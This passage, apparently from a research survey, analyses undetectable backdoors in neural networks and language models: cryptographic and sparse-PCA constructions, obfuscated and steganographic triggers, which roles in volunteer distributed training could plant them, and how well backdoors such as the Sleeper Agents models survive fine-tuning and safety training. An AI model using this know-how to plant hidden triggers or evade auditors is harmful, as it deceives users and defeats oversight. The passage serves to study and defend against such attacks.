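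Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, checked whether the construction could be built with ordinary tools, using numpy and scipy, two standard libraries for scientific computing. In statistical tests of the weights and the model's behaviour, they found no detectable difference between clean and backdoored models, even as they varied the share of non-zero entries in the key.

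These tests are weaker evidence than the proof, because a much cruder disguise might also pass a handful of standard tests. Most of the reported results also use a sampler that only approximates the banded distribution, although the team derived an exact one and confirmed its formula to machine precision. The team did not try to reproduce the argument that links CLWE to lattices. Their work shows that planting this backdoor takes modest programming resources, but the claim that nobody can detect it still depends on the mathematics.

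### Random ReLU networks and sparse PCA

The second white-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues uses a different network with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by random weights and applies a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The model averages the results and outputs yes if the average exceeds a threshold.

In a clean model, the weights have variance 1 in every direction. In the backdoored model, the variance is slightly larger, 1 + θ, in one secret direction s, which has only a few non-zero entries. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple λ of s to the input. Because the weights vary more along s, this raises the average output above the threshold. The backdoor can only turn a no into a yes.

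Detecting the secret direction is known as the sparse PCA problem. When there are about as many units as input dimensions, the weights vary more in some directions than in others by chance, which hides a small planted increase in variation. An auditor can't practically test every sparse direction, because there are about 2.4 × 10⁵⁷ ways to choose even 30 nonzero entries out of 1,000.

The hardness of sparse PCA rests on the planted clique conjecture. Suppose someone builds a network by tossing a coin to decide whether to connect each pair of points, then secretly connects every pair within a small group. The conjecture is that no efficient method can detect the group if it is much smaller than the square root of the number of points. This assumption is separate from the lattice assumption behind the random Fourier features construction. Choudhary and colleagues describe both white-box constructions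 as resting on sparse PCA, but the 2022 paper uses it only for the ReLU network.

The result is also weaker in two other ways. Goldwasser and colleagues only sketch the proof that the trigger works. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the auditor's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense. It might shrink as slowly as 1/log n, for instance.

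A rough calculation suggests that the secret direction adds little power here too. With θ = 1, λ = 3 and a threshold of 1, an ordinary input of length 1 gives an average of about 0.40. Adding the trigger raises the average to about 1.74, but adding any other vector of length 3 at right angles to the input instead raises it to about 1.26, which also exceeds the threshold. Someone without the key could therefore get the same answer by making the input larger, unless the bank rejected inputs of unusual size.

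### Models that everyone obfuscates

Random features are a poor match for modern networks, which learn nearly all their weights. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) covers far more models, but its result holds only if honest developers obfuscate their models before release.

The scrambling uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a procedure that rewrites a program without changing what it computes. If two programs of equal size give the same output for every input, no efficient test can distinguish their obfuscated versions. An honest developer trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The attacker does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it.

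Obfuscation alone is not enough, because the clean and backdoored circuits give different outputs when the trigger is present. Goldwasser and colleagues had already doubted that obfuscation could give a white-box guarantee for this sort of backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues solve this problem by adding a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that looks random. The circuit stores the generator's output for a secret seed, and the backdoor activates only if the input contains a seed that produces that output.

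The proof that nobody can detect this backdoor has three steps:

1. Replace the stored output with a truly random string of the same length. No efficient test can notice, because that is what it means for the generator to be secure.
2. The random string almost certainly matches no seed. With 128-bit seeds and 256-bit outputs, the chance of a match is at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The backdoor can therefore never open, and the circuit computes exactly what the clean one does.
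3. Since the two circuits now agree on every input, obfuscation makes them indistinguishable.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions and secure indistinguishability obfuscation exist. If an efficient test could tell the original backdoored model from a clean one, one of these steps in the proof would fail, and that would break one of the assumptions. A digital signature in the trigger prevents others from copying it.

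For an image or a table of numbers, the attacker hides the seed in the least significant digits of the input. Text has no such digits, so the version for language models assumes a steganographic function, which hides a message inside ordinary text. In the paper's example, a normal spelling stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1, so a 128-bit seed would need at least 128 words that the attacker could plausibly misspell. The released network contains both an honest and a malicious language model, and the seed switches it from the honest one to the malicious one. Kalavasis and colleagues do not prove that this version resists copying.

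They describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues add that this kind of obfuscation is still far too inefficient for practical use, and that the honest models are contrived because they have to contain obfuscated circuits too. The theorem does not cover ordinary networks, and an auditor who receives an obfuscated one would at least know that it had gone through an unusual process and could refuse it for that reason.

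### Transformers with a trigger nobody can find

Draguns and colleagues (2024) designed backdoors for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, these backdoors are unelicitable, which means that no efficient search can find an input that activates them, even with full access to the weights. The attacker writes a cryptographic function as a small program, compiles it into transformer modules and builds these into the model.

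This gives a language model the same kind of locked trigger that the signature construction gives a classifier. It also has a similar weakness, because the backdoor is not fully undetectable to someone with white-box access. The compiled modules are part of the network, and an auditor may recognise that they do not look like the product of training. Trigger search is therefore unsuited to finding such a backdoor, but inspecting the weights might reveal it.

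### Hiding a change in a trained model

Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to plant white-box undetectable backdoors in image-recognition networks that people use. In both, the attacker starts with a properly trained model and changes some of its final layers.

Choudhary and colleagues adapt the sparse PCA idea. They choose a secret direction s with few non-zero entries and select some columns of each weight matrix near the end of the network. If w is the original column, they replace it with:

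w + η + ξ × s

Here η is random Gaussian noise spread over the whole column, and ξ is a random number that sets the strength of the backdoor in that column. The attacker optimises the trigger, a small change to the image, so that the earlier layers produce a strong signal in the direction s. The altered layers pass this signal on, and the last one turns it into a high score for the attacker's chosen label.

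The clean model in this version of the game is w + η, the original weights plus noise, with no backdoor. Distinguishing it from the backdoored model is at least as hard as sparse PCA. That remains true if the auditor has the original weights and subtracts them, because the clean model then leaves only noise, while the backdoored model leaves noise with a faint hidden direction. The team also proves that the noisy model gives the same answers as the original, provided the original is never too close to a tie between two labels.

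Eggen and colleagues object that nobody trains models and then adds noise of this kind, so the comparison is not with a naturally occurring clean model. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this does not matter, because the noisy model behaves exactly like a clean one. A sound detector therefore has to accept it, and will then have to accept the backdoored model too.

That argument works against an auditor who wants to flag only models that really have backdoors. A stricter auditor could still reject any model with unexplained noise, though this would also mean rejecting some harmless ones. An auditor who has the original weights could see at once that somebody had changed them. Without the original weights, the noise might be hard to notice, but the proof does not establish this.

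The team tested the attack on three types of network and three sets of images. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered images. Three existing detectors, which all try to reconstruct a trigger, had an average advantage of 0.12 across the tests, which corresponds to being correct about 56% of the time.

The altered models lost between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on clean images. If the noisy reference model answers exactly as the original does, it should lose no accuracy, so an auditor who knew the original's accuracy could notice the altered model's loss with an ordinary benchmark. The proof guarantees only that the auditor's advantage approaches zero as the layers get wider, and the tested networks may be too small for that guarantee to mean much.

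Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial reference but give up the proof. They observe that a network that can distinguish cats from dogs must contain an internal direction that separates the two. They find such a direction by training a simple classifier on the network's activations, keep only its largest entries, and stretch the weights of a late layer along it. A trigger then pushes an image of one class across the boundary into the other. The attacker merges the altered layer into the output layer, so the architecture stays the same and only the output weights differ from a clean model's.

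The attack had a high success rate and almost no effect on accuracy in tests on a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, two widely used image networks. It also reportedly withstood several defences, including attempts to remove the backdoor.

They argue that the backdoor is undetectable because an auditor would have to decide which of two unknown distributions the weights came from, one for clean models and one for backdoored ones. They conjecture that this is intractable in practice. No known hard problem supports the conjecture, so the evidence for it is that the tests tried so far have failed to find the backdoor. The cryptographic approach was meant to improve on that kind of evidence. The attack also assumes that the auditor has no clean copy of the model, since an auditor with one could compare the output layers directly.

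### A backdoor that unlimited computing would not reveal

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that backdoors can be statistically undetectable in a class of deep networks. The first layer of these networks uses random Gaussian weights to compress n input numbers into m numbers, where m is much smaller than n. Training never changes these weights. The later layers can learn freely as long as they neither stretch nor shrink the differences between inputs too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness values of an image.

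A layer that compresses so many possible inputs into so few numbers must give almost the same result for some very different inputs. Such pairs exist in clean models too, but nobody knows how to find them efficiently. The attacker draws the first layer together with a secret list of whole numbers, z, that the layer maps to nearly zero. Adding z to any input leaves the output nearly unchanged. Apart from this initial draw, the attacker trains the network honestly.

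The payload therefore differs from those in the other constructions. The attacker cannot choose a label, but they can change an input substantially while the model continues to treat it as the original. This could help someone disguise a prohibited image, for example, or create a false match in a recognition system. The paper also suggests a benign use, in which a developer reveals z to prove that they trained the model.

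For a layer that compresses n numbers into m, the total variation distance between clean and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, even an auditor with unlimited computing power would have an advantage of no more than roughly 0.1. This bound is not negligible, so an auditor might do slightly better than guessing. But it does not depend on any unproven assumption, so no future algorithm can overcome it.

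Cryptography serves only to show that the attacker has an advantage over everyone else. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, no efficient method can find a pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close as those the attacker can produce. The gap grows roughly as 2^(n/m), which is 2¹⁰⁰ in the example, before dividing by smaller factors. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find such pairs, but they would not prove that anyone planted a backdoor, because clean models contain them too.

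The paper also includes a small demonstration with pictures of clothing. After the secret list was added to an image of an ankle boot, the network placed the altered image much closer to the original than it placed an image of another ankle boot. The paper calls these experiments preliminary.

### Comparing the constructions

None of these papers proves white-box undetectability for a language model trained and released in the ordinary way. Each one restricts the type of model, changes what counts as a clean model, or proves only part of the guarantee.

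| Construction | Models covered | Assumption | What is proved | What is only measured or conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | One-way functions | Black-box undetectability; no efficient search finds a trigger, even with the weights | Nothing measured; the checking circuit stays visible |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | One hidden layer with random weights | Worst-case lattice problems, through CLWE | White-box undetectability | Nothing measured in 2022 |
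| Goldwasser and colleagues, random ReLU | One hidden layer with random weights | Planted clique, through sparse PCA | White-box undetectability, with a sketched proof that the trigger works | Nothing measured |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks, including language models | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation; also steganography for text | White-box undetectability among obfuscated models | Nothing measured |
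| Draguns and colleagues | Transformer language models | Security of the built-in cryptographic function | No efficient search finds a trigger, even with the weights | Not fully white-box undetectable |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Sparse PCA, and a clean model with added noise | White-box undetectability against that noisy model, as layers get wider | Attack success, accuracy loss and evasion of three detectors |
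| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | The auditor has no clean copy | No proof of undetectability | Undetectability conjectured; attack success and resistance to defences measured |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | None for undetectability; lattice problems for the attacker's advantage | Statistical white-box undetectability, up to about √(m/n) | Small demonstration on clothing images |
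| Collins and colleagues | Random Fourier features | Same as the 2022 construction | No new proof | No difference found by standard statistical tests |

The white-box proofs also assume the attacker has a great deal of control. The attacker draws an entire random layer, prepares the whole model for obfuscation, or makes the last changes to the weights before release. A contributor to a volunteer run may not be able to do any of these things.

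## Whether a volunteer could plant an undetectable backdoor

In the bank example from Goldwasser and colleagues, one outside firm draws the random starting weights, runs every training step and delivers the finished file. A volunteer run splits this work among many people, most of whom control very little of it. Whether a proof applies to a volunteer therefore depends on whether that volunteer does the part of the work the attack needs.

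The table compares the attacker in each proof with three roles in a volunteer run. The proofs cover only a single attacker who trains or supplies the model, so the last three columns are inference, as is any reasoning about the roles below that doesn't cite a source.

| Construction | What the attacker controls | Contributor of averaged updates | Holder of a pipeline stage | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
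| Random layers (Goldwasser and colleagues; Bogdanov and colleagues) | The random draw of a layer that training never changes | No | No, unless they draw a frozen layer | Only if the model has such a layer |
| Locked triggers (signatures; Draguns and colleagues) | The finished network | Not studied | Not studied | Yes, but an auditor may see the added circuit |
| Obfuscated networks (Kalavasis and colleagues) | The whole network before release | No | No | In theory, but the obfuscation would be obvious |
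| Sparse change to a trained classifier (Choudhary and colleagues) | The final layers of a trained model | Not studied | Not studied | Closest match, but only for image classifiers |

### A contributor of averaged updates

In a run like Covenant-72B, a contributor doesn't choose the starting weights. They also can't set the final value of any weight, because the run averages their upload with others and later rounds change the weight again.

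This rules out the random-layer constructions, which need a layer whose random weights are drawn in a precise way and never altered afterwards. Ordinary language models usually have no such layer. Even if a contributor could create the right pattern partway through training, the backdoor might not last, because Goldwasser and colleagues leave open how well their white-box backdoors would survive further training.

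A volunteer cannot use obfuscation to hide a backdoor, because an upload can change the network's weights but not its structure. To plant a locked trigger, the volunteer would have to build an exact logic circuit out of weights that other people keep changing. That looks very hard, though nobody has proved it impossible. Even if the volunteer succeeded, an auditor might recognise the circuit.

Choudhary and colleagues describe a sparse change, a faint pattern hidden in random noise, that is harder to rule out. A contributor could upload such a change, although compression might remove part of it.

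Later honest training would not make the pattern easier to detect. If an efficient test could detect it in the finished model, an auditor could take the weights from just after the attack, run the remaining training and apply the test, which would contradict the proof. But that training might destroy the payload. The proof would also compare the attack with a run in which somebody uploaded pure noise, which honest contributors don't do, so an organiser who kept the uploads could reject both the noise and the attack.

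A contributor's easiest option is probably to train on private poisoned text, but no proof shows that this method is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues say that data poisoning would probably fail their white-box standard for undetectability, because existing statistical defences suggest that it leaves traces.

### The holder of a pipeline stage

A contributor who holds a stage has complete layers on their own machine, but in Agora, averaging with the other copies of that stage dilutes any change they make. Pluralis keeps the first and last stages, so contributors also cannot reach the first layer, which Bogdanov and colleagues tamper with, or the last layer, where the attack by Choudhary and colleagues produces the chosen label.

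According to Avraham and colleagues, the first machine to join a new stage in Agora keeps its own random weights, which become the starting weights for that stage. Only Pluralis machines took part in the first 5,000 steps of the 8B run, so they presumably supplied the starting weights for every stage. If a run were open to the public from the first step, a stranger could supply them. Supplying the starting weights still would not be enough for the random-layer constructions, because training would change those weights.

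Agora's model has some parts that training doesn't change. One is a fixed table of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. Another is a shared matrix that compresses the messages between stages from 5,120 numbers per token to about 51. Both look a little like the frozen compressing layer in Bogdanov and colleagues' attack, but that attack doesn't carry over directly to either.

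Their attacker adds a long list of whole numbers to the input, but a prompt can only select rows from the embedding table. The compressing matrix loses no information, because the model's design keeps the relevant part of the activations within the space the 51 numbers describe. All stages must share these fixed parts, so whoever sets up the run is better placed to tamper with them than a contributor is.

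A contributor who held the only copy of a stage would have much more power. Ersoy and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant an ordinary backdoor from a single middle stage, but nobody has studied whether the sparse change would work from there. Choudhary and colleagues pass their signal through consecutive fully connected layers until it reaches the output. In a language model, other contributors' layers, including attention layers, would lie between a middle stage and the output, and the signal might not get through them.

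### A coordinator or last-stage operator

The person who prepares the final file comes closest to the attacker in the proofs. Choudhary and colleagues assume an attacker who has full control of a trained model, knows what kind of data it was trained on and distributes the model to users. This attacker doesn't need to influence the starting weights or any training step. Someone who controlled only the last stage would have part of this power, since the attack changes only layers near the output.

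The attack would still need substantial changes to work on a language model. Its trigger is a small adjustment to an image's pixels, whereas a prompt consists of whole tokens. It raises the score for one label, but a harmful reply usually takes many tokens in the right order.

The proof might not apply to language models either. It assumes that the original model's top answer is never nearly tied with another. A language model often has several almost equally likely next tokens, and even slight noise could change which one ranks first. None of this proves that a version for language models is impossible.

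Contributors' copies offer some protection against a last-minute change to the model. Contributors to Covenant-72B each held the whole model and applied the same averages, so anyone who kept a copy from the last round could compare it with the released file and ask the organisers to explain any difference. This check is weaker for Agora because contributors never held the first or last stage, and their copies of the middle stages differed slightly from one another.

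### Making the starting weights public

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to stop an attacker from tampering with the initial randomness. The person checking the work can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove they drew the numbers correctly, or several servers can generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest. The organisers of a volunteer run could publish a number generated by several servers, called a seed, along with the program that turns it into starting weights.

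A public seed would rule out the random-layer constructions, whose only tampering is in the random draw. Training never changes the random layer, so an auditor could regenerate it from the seed and compare it with the released weights, allowing for rounding. To check layers that training does change, an auditor would have to repeat the training.

A public seed would not restrict what anyone did after training began. A contributor could still train on poisoned text or falsify gradients, and a coordinator could still edit the final file. The attack by Choudhary and colleagues starts from an honestly trained model, so a public seed would not affect it.

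Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss proofs that the whole training run was carried out honestly. These would cover the later steps, but they require considerably more work than the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues add that this approach works only when the outsider supplies nothing but computing power. Volunteer contributors roughly fit that description, but a coordinator also chooses the architecture and the training method.

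### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

An auditor of a released model has to search for a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a different task, in which the defender receives a model and one input and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. A company could run such a check on each prompt while the model is in use. Their game uses functions that answer 0 or 1:

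1. The attacker chooses a clean function f and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class of functions. It has to disagree with f on x\*, but it may disagree on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input or f\* with x\*. The defender then says which pair it is.

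The defender can read the whole function and draw further inputs from the distribution.

The order of the steps matters because an attacker who knew the trigger in advance could disguise the backdoored function as a clean one. Christiano and colleagues give the example of functions that return 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who already knew the trigger x\* could choose a clean function that returns 1 on x\* and a backdoored function that returns 1 on a different input.

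In both cases the defender would almost always see the same kind of function, with one special input at a random place and a second input on which it outputs 0, so they could do no better than guess. Drawing the trigger after the attacker has committed to f prevents this trick.

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class of functions is. The VC dimension measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best guaranteed probability of winning is roughly:

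max(½, 1 − c × VC dimension × ε)

The defender almost always wins if the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the function class. A rarer backdoor is easier to catch in this game because the function's ordinary behaviour gives the defender more evidence of what the answer should have been.

The defender records the suspect function's answers on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and uses them to predict its answer on the suspicious input. A sample of that size has at most about a one in five chance of including an input that the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes the majority prediction. If the majority prediction differs from the function's answer, the defender rejects the input.

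For example, suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. Each sample would contain about 200,000 inputs, and with enough votes the defender would be wrong at most about 0.15% of the time.

The general method takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. They also found an even faster defence for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. This defence rejects any input that passes through unusually many questions, since a tree needs many questions to single out one rare input. Their proof assumes all inputs are equally likely.

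They also prove that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do meaningfully better than guessing against every circuit of reasonable size. The attacker can obfuscate the circuit so well that even someone holding the trigger cannot recognise it as the trigger.

These results are compatible with the proofs of undetectable backdoors. The auditor in Goldwasser and colleagues' game receives only a model, whereas the defender in this game may also receive the trigger, which the attacker does not choose. A defender could therefore recognise a backdoor's trigger in use even if no efficient inspection of the model could detect the backdoor.

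The results offer limited help against a real contributor, who would choose their own trigger. It is also unclear how to apply the defence to a large language model. Relearning the model's behaviour from samples many times could take more compute than the original training.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training process might help the defender. In their obfuscated example, the attacker builds the backdoored function from a secret key, and anyone with the original key could easily spot the trigger. In a volunteer run, stored uploads might contain clues, but they would not include what a contributor computed in private.

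### Two ways to misread the proofs

Auditing can still be useful despite the proofs, because none of those published covers a backdoor that a contributor of averaged updates is known to be able to plant in a language model. Such a contributor would more likely use poisoned text, and Microsoft's scanner detected most of the fixed-insult backdoors planted that way, though under favourable conditions. An auditor can also check the model's structure for frozen random layers, obfuscated circuits and unexplained modules.

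Nobody has caught a volunteer using one of these constructions, but dismissing the proofs for that reason would be equally wrong, because a successful backdoor might go undetected. The white-box proofs have also moved closer to practice since 2022, from networks with one hidden layer to trained image classifiers.

The claim that no efficient test exists is a theorem about a particular construction and a particular kind of clean model, and it depends on a stated assumption. It covers tools that nobody has invented yet, but it may not hold if the attacker has less control or honest models look different. The separate claim that no current tool works is based on the tests people have tried so far, and a better tool could overturn it.

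Choudhary and colleagues offer evidence for both claims, with a proof that depends on their noisy reference model and with experiments on only three detectors. Nobody has published a proof for a language model backdoored through averaged uploads, or tried the current scanners on one, so neither claim has been established for that case.

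## What ordinary fine-tuning and continued training do to a backdoor

People who download a model usually train it further before they use it. A company might fine-tune it on its own customer emails, and a research group might continue the original training on newer text. This further training could damage a backdoor even if every test has missed it. The effect depends on whether the training changes the weights that the backdoor relies on.

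### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

Clean fine-tuning is further training on data that contains no trigger. An attacker who plants a backdoor through training wants normal behaviour on ordinary prompts and the payload on triggered ones, and so reduces a loss with two terms:

L(θ) = L_clean(θ) + L_backdoor(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. L_clean measures the model's errors on ordinary text, and L_backdoor is low when the model is likely to produce the payload after the trigger. A user who fine-tunes on clean data reduces only L_clean. The user's examples don't contain the trigger, so they don't penalise the model for producing the payload. The backdoor fades only if the updates happen to disturb weights that both the backdoor and ordinary behaviour depend on.

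In a toy model, a backdoor's payload appears whenever u + s is greater than 2.5, where u comes from weights that only the trigger activates and s from weights that ordinary text also uses. Clean fine-tuning in this model pushes s to zero and leaves u unchanged. A backdoor with u = 3 and s = 1 drops from 4 to 3 and keeps working. One with u = 1 and s = 4 starts out stronger, at 5, but drops to 1 and stops working.

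Real weights do not divide this neatly, although some come close. For example, if the trigger contains a rare token that never appears in the user's data, training on that data usually does not correct the numbers that represent the token at the model's input.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate what a single clean update does to the backdoor:

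change in L_backdoor ≈ −η × (g_backdoor · g_clean)

The learning rate η sets the size of the update. Each g is the gradient of one of the two losses, a list of how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. If the dot product of the two gradients is negative, an update that improves ordinary behaviour also raises the backdoor loss, which weakens the backdoor. With η = 0.01 and a dot product of −2, one update raises the backdoor loss by 0.02. If the dot product is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor, and if it is zero, clean training has no effect on it.

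A higher learning rate should therefore increase each update's effect, whether it weakens or strengthens the backdoor. More steps add more updates, but later ones have less effect because g_clean shrinks as the model fits the new data. Text on the backdoor's subject is more likely to involve the weights that the backdoor shares, but if the model already handles such text well, g_clean is small from the start and little changes. The formula is accurate only for small updates, because both gradients change during training.

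Zhan and colleagues tested two of the factors in the formula, the backdoor's strength (how low L_backdoor was before clean training) and how well its gradients agreed with those of clean training. They first compared versions of a backdoored model that had similar gradient agreement but differed in strength. After clean training, the weakest backdoors had an attack success rate of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. When they held strength roughly constant, backdoors with better gradient agreement generally survived better too. An auditor cannot calculate either quantity, because both require the trigger and the payload.

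Training on clean data does penalise a backdoor that also activates without its trigger. Two of the team's test versions produced the payload on 99% and 87% of clean prompts, and both stopped working within one pass through the fine-tuning data. Their gradients also opposed clean training, so activating without the trigger may not be the only reason they stopped working. Ordinary behavioural tests would catch a backdoor that activates this often on clean prompts.

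### A backdoor from one pipeline stage

Ersoy and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives in a setting that resembles a volunteer run. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model on conversations about finance and divided its layers into four equal stages. The attacker held only the second stage and could not read the text entering or leaving the model, but knew the starting model and which layers the stage contained. The trigger was the word SUDO at the end of a dangerous request, and the payload was a helpful answer instead of a refusal.

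The team compared three runs that used the same starting model and finance data: one without an attack, one in which the attacker introduced the backdoor gradually, and one in which the attacker introduced all of it at the start. They measured the loss on finance conversations the model had not seen, and used a separate safety model to judge its replies to dangerous requests.

The gradual attack barely affected the loss, but the model gave unsafe replies to 94% of dangerous requests that contained the trigger. The figure was 20% in the run without an attack, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals. The backdoor therefore accounts for most of the 94%, but not necessarily all of it.

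The team then trained the models on safe replies to dangerous requests. The gradual backdoor still worked on more than 60% of triggered requests, whereas the one introduced all at once disappeared. The experiment does not establish why. One possible reason is that the gradual insertion finished later, so fewer steps of clean training followed it. The rest of the model may also have adapted to the backdoor as it was added.

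This safety training used a tenth of the learning rate of the finance fine-tuning and ran for 500 steps instead of 750. That made it 15 times weaker as measured by learning rate multiplied by steps, a crude measure of how far training can move the weights. Stronger safety training might have removed more of the backdoor. However, the safety examples came from the same collection of dangerous requests that the attacker had used, which should have favoured the defender.

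The model was also small, and the attacker held the only copy of the stage, whereas in Agora averaging would have diluted the insertion. The 60% figure is therefore evidence that a backdoor from one stage can survive some safety training, but it doesn't predict the survival rate in a large volunteer run.

### Safety training and sleeper agents

The best-known earlier test of safety training appeared in the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which introduced the insult and year backdoors. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), some of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors persisted through three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model examples of good replies to copy. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own replies and rewards the better ones. Adversarial training searches for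 prompts that make the model misbehave and trains it to respond properly to them.

Zhan and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning rewarded helpful, honest and harmless replies, and that the insecure-code backdoor remained active afterwards. In one version, the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often than before when the trigger was present. Hubinger and colleagues considered random variation and a general improvement in the model's abilities as possible explanations.

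Huang and colleagues report that adversarial training may teach models to recognise their triggers better instead of removing the backdoor behaviour. The two-term loss suggests how this could happen. If the search for bad prompts finds only near misses, training penalises the payload on those prompts but never on the real trigger. The model can then lower its loss by becoming more exact about what activates the backdoor, which would also make the trigger harder to guess in a later audit.

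### Clean text after poisoned text

A backdoor planted during a volunteer run has to survive any training left in the run. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) offers two kinds of evidence on this.

Researchers first trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, scattering poisoned documents at random through the training text. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish when they encountered a trigger. The backdoor didn't work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked about equally well in every size of model, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

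The 13-billion-weight model was trained on 260 billion tokens, with an average of about a billion tokens of clean text between poisoned documents. The effects of the documents still added up, which suggests that the model forgot each one slowly. Poisoned documents continued to appear until about the end of the run, so the experiment did not test what happens when the poisoning stops.

The team separately tested how continued training on clean text affects a backdoor, using Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights and published checkpoints. They resumed training from the halfway point and added a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. Once the attack success rate was close to 100%, they trained the model on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples with clean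 ones.

The team tried only three mixtures and did not claim a general rule. One backdoor's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so a ranking based on early measurements would have been wrong.

These tests were short compared with a full training run. A backdoor planted at Pythia's halfway checkpoint, after 71,000 steps, would have to last through about 71,000 more in a real run. That is more than 20 times the 3,000 steps in the test, and the slow early decline is not enough to tell whether it would last. A contributor who attacks near the end of a run has a much easier task. If organisers have kept the uploads but can examine only some of them, it is sensible to start with those from the last few weeks.

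### One new task after another

Users often fine-tune a model several times for different purposes. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors under this kind of repeated training. Their models classified film reviews as positive or negative, but replied "sorry, I cannot answer that" when the trigger was present. The team fine-tuned the backdoored models first on clean film reviews, then on programming and school mathematics.

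The team compared four kinds of backdoor. The first used a trigger made of rare tokens, and the second used a trigger chosen to make the payload as likely as possible. The third was made by editing the weights directly. The fourth, P-Trojan, used a trigger chosen so that clean training would tend to preserve the backdoor. The table gives the attack success rate at release, after training on the clean reviews, and after training on the other tasks.

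| Backdoor | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-token trigger | 46% → 0% → 0% | 87% → 4% → 2% |
| Trigger chosen for the payload | 100% → 4% → 17% | 100% → 77% → 29% |
| Direct weight edit | 53% → 54% → 52% | 49% → 53% → 55% |
| P-Trojan | 100% → 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% → 100% |

Fine-tuning on clean reviews almost eliminated the rare-token backdoor in both models, so it can work well against a simple attack. It had no measurable effect on the backdoors planted by editing weights, though these worked only about half the time to begin with. This matters for a volunteer run because contributors can also edit weights directly. In the Qwen model, the success rate of the backdoor whose trigger was chosen for the payload fell to 4% and then rose to 17% during training on unrelated tasks, so a low rate at one point may not last through the next round of training.

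P-Trojan's perfect scores in the last round depended partly on clean film reviews that the team had mixed into the programming and mathematics data. This is a common way to stop a model forgetting an earlier task, but here it also helped preserve the backdoor. When the team left the reviews out for the Qwen model, P-Trojan's success rate fell to 67%, and the model's accuracy on reviews fell from about 88% to 81%.

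Cui and colleagues explain the results with a measure of how closely the backdoor's gradient and the clean gradient point in the same direction, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The measure was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for the rare-token backdoor, whose success rate fell from 100% to 70% in that comparison. At first sight this is puzzling, since the formula for a single update predicts that any positive value should strengthen the backdoor. Their bound for a whole round of fine-tuning suggests an answer:

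new L_backdoor ≤ old L_backdoor + (β/2) × Δ² − v × Δ × G × cos

Here cos is the directional measure, Δ is a limit on how far the weights move in total, and β, v and G are positive constants. The last term favours the backdoor and grows in proportion to Δ. The middle term allows for damage and grows with the square of Δ, so it dominates once the weights have moved far enough. The bound rules out weakening only when:

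Δ ≤ 2 × v × G × cos / β

Cui and colleagues say that, with perfect alignment, clean fine-tuning would not raise the backdoor loss. Their bound guarantees this only if the changes to the weights are small enough and the model stays at least as good at the clean task. The version without film reviews got worse at that task. The team measured alignment at the model's final layer rather than across all its weights, so the figures of 0.20 and 0.60 only roughly indicate the quantity in the one-update formula.

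All of these models had 1.5 billion weights or fewer, and the payload was a fixed sentence. P-Trojan's attacker also controlled the trigger and all of the backdoor training before release. The paper does not test an attacker with less control, such as a contributor whose uploads go into an average.

### Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

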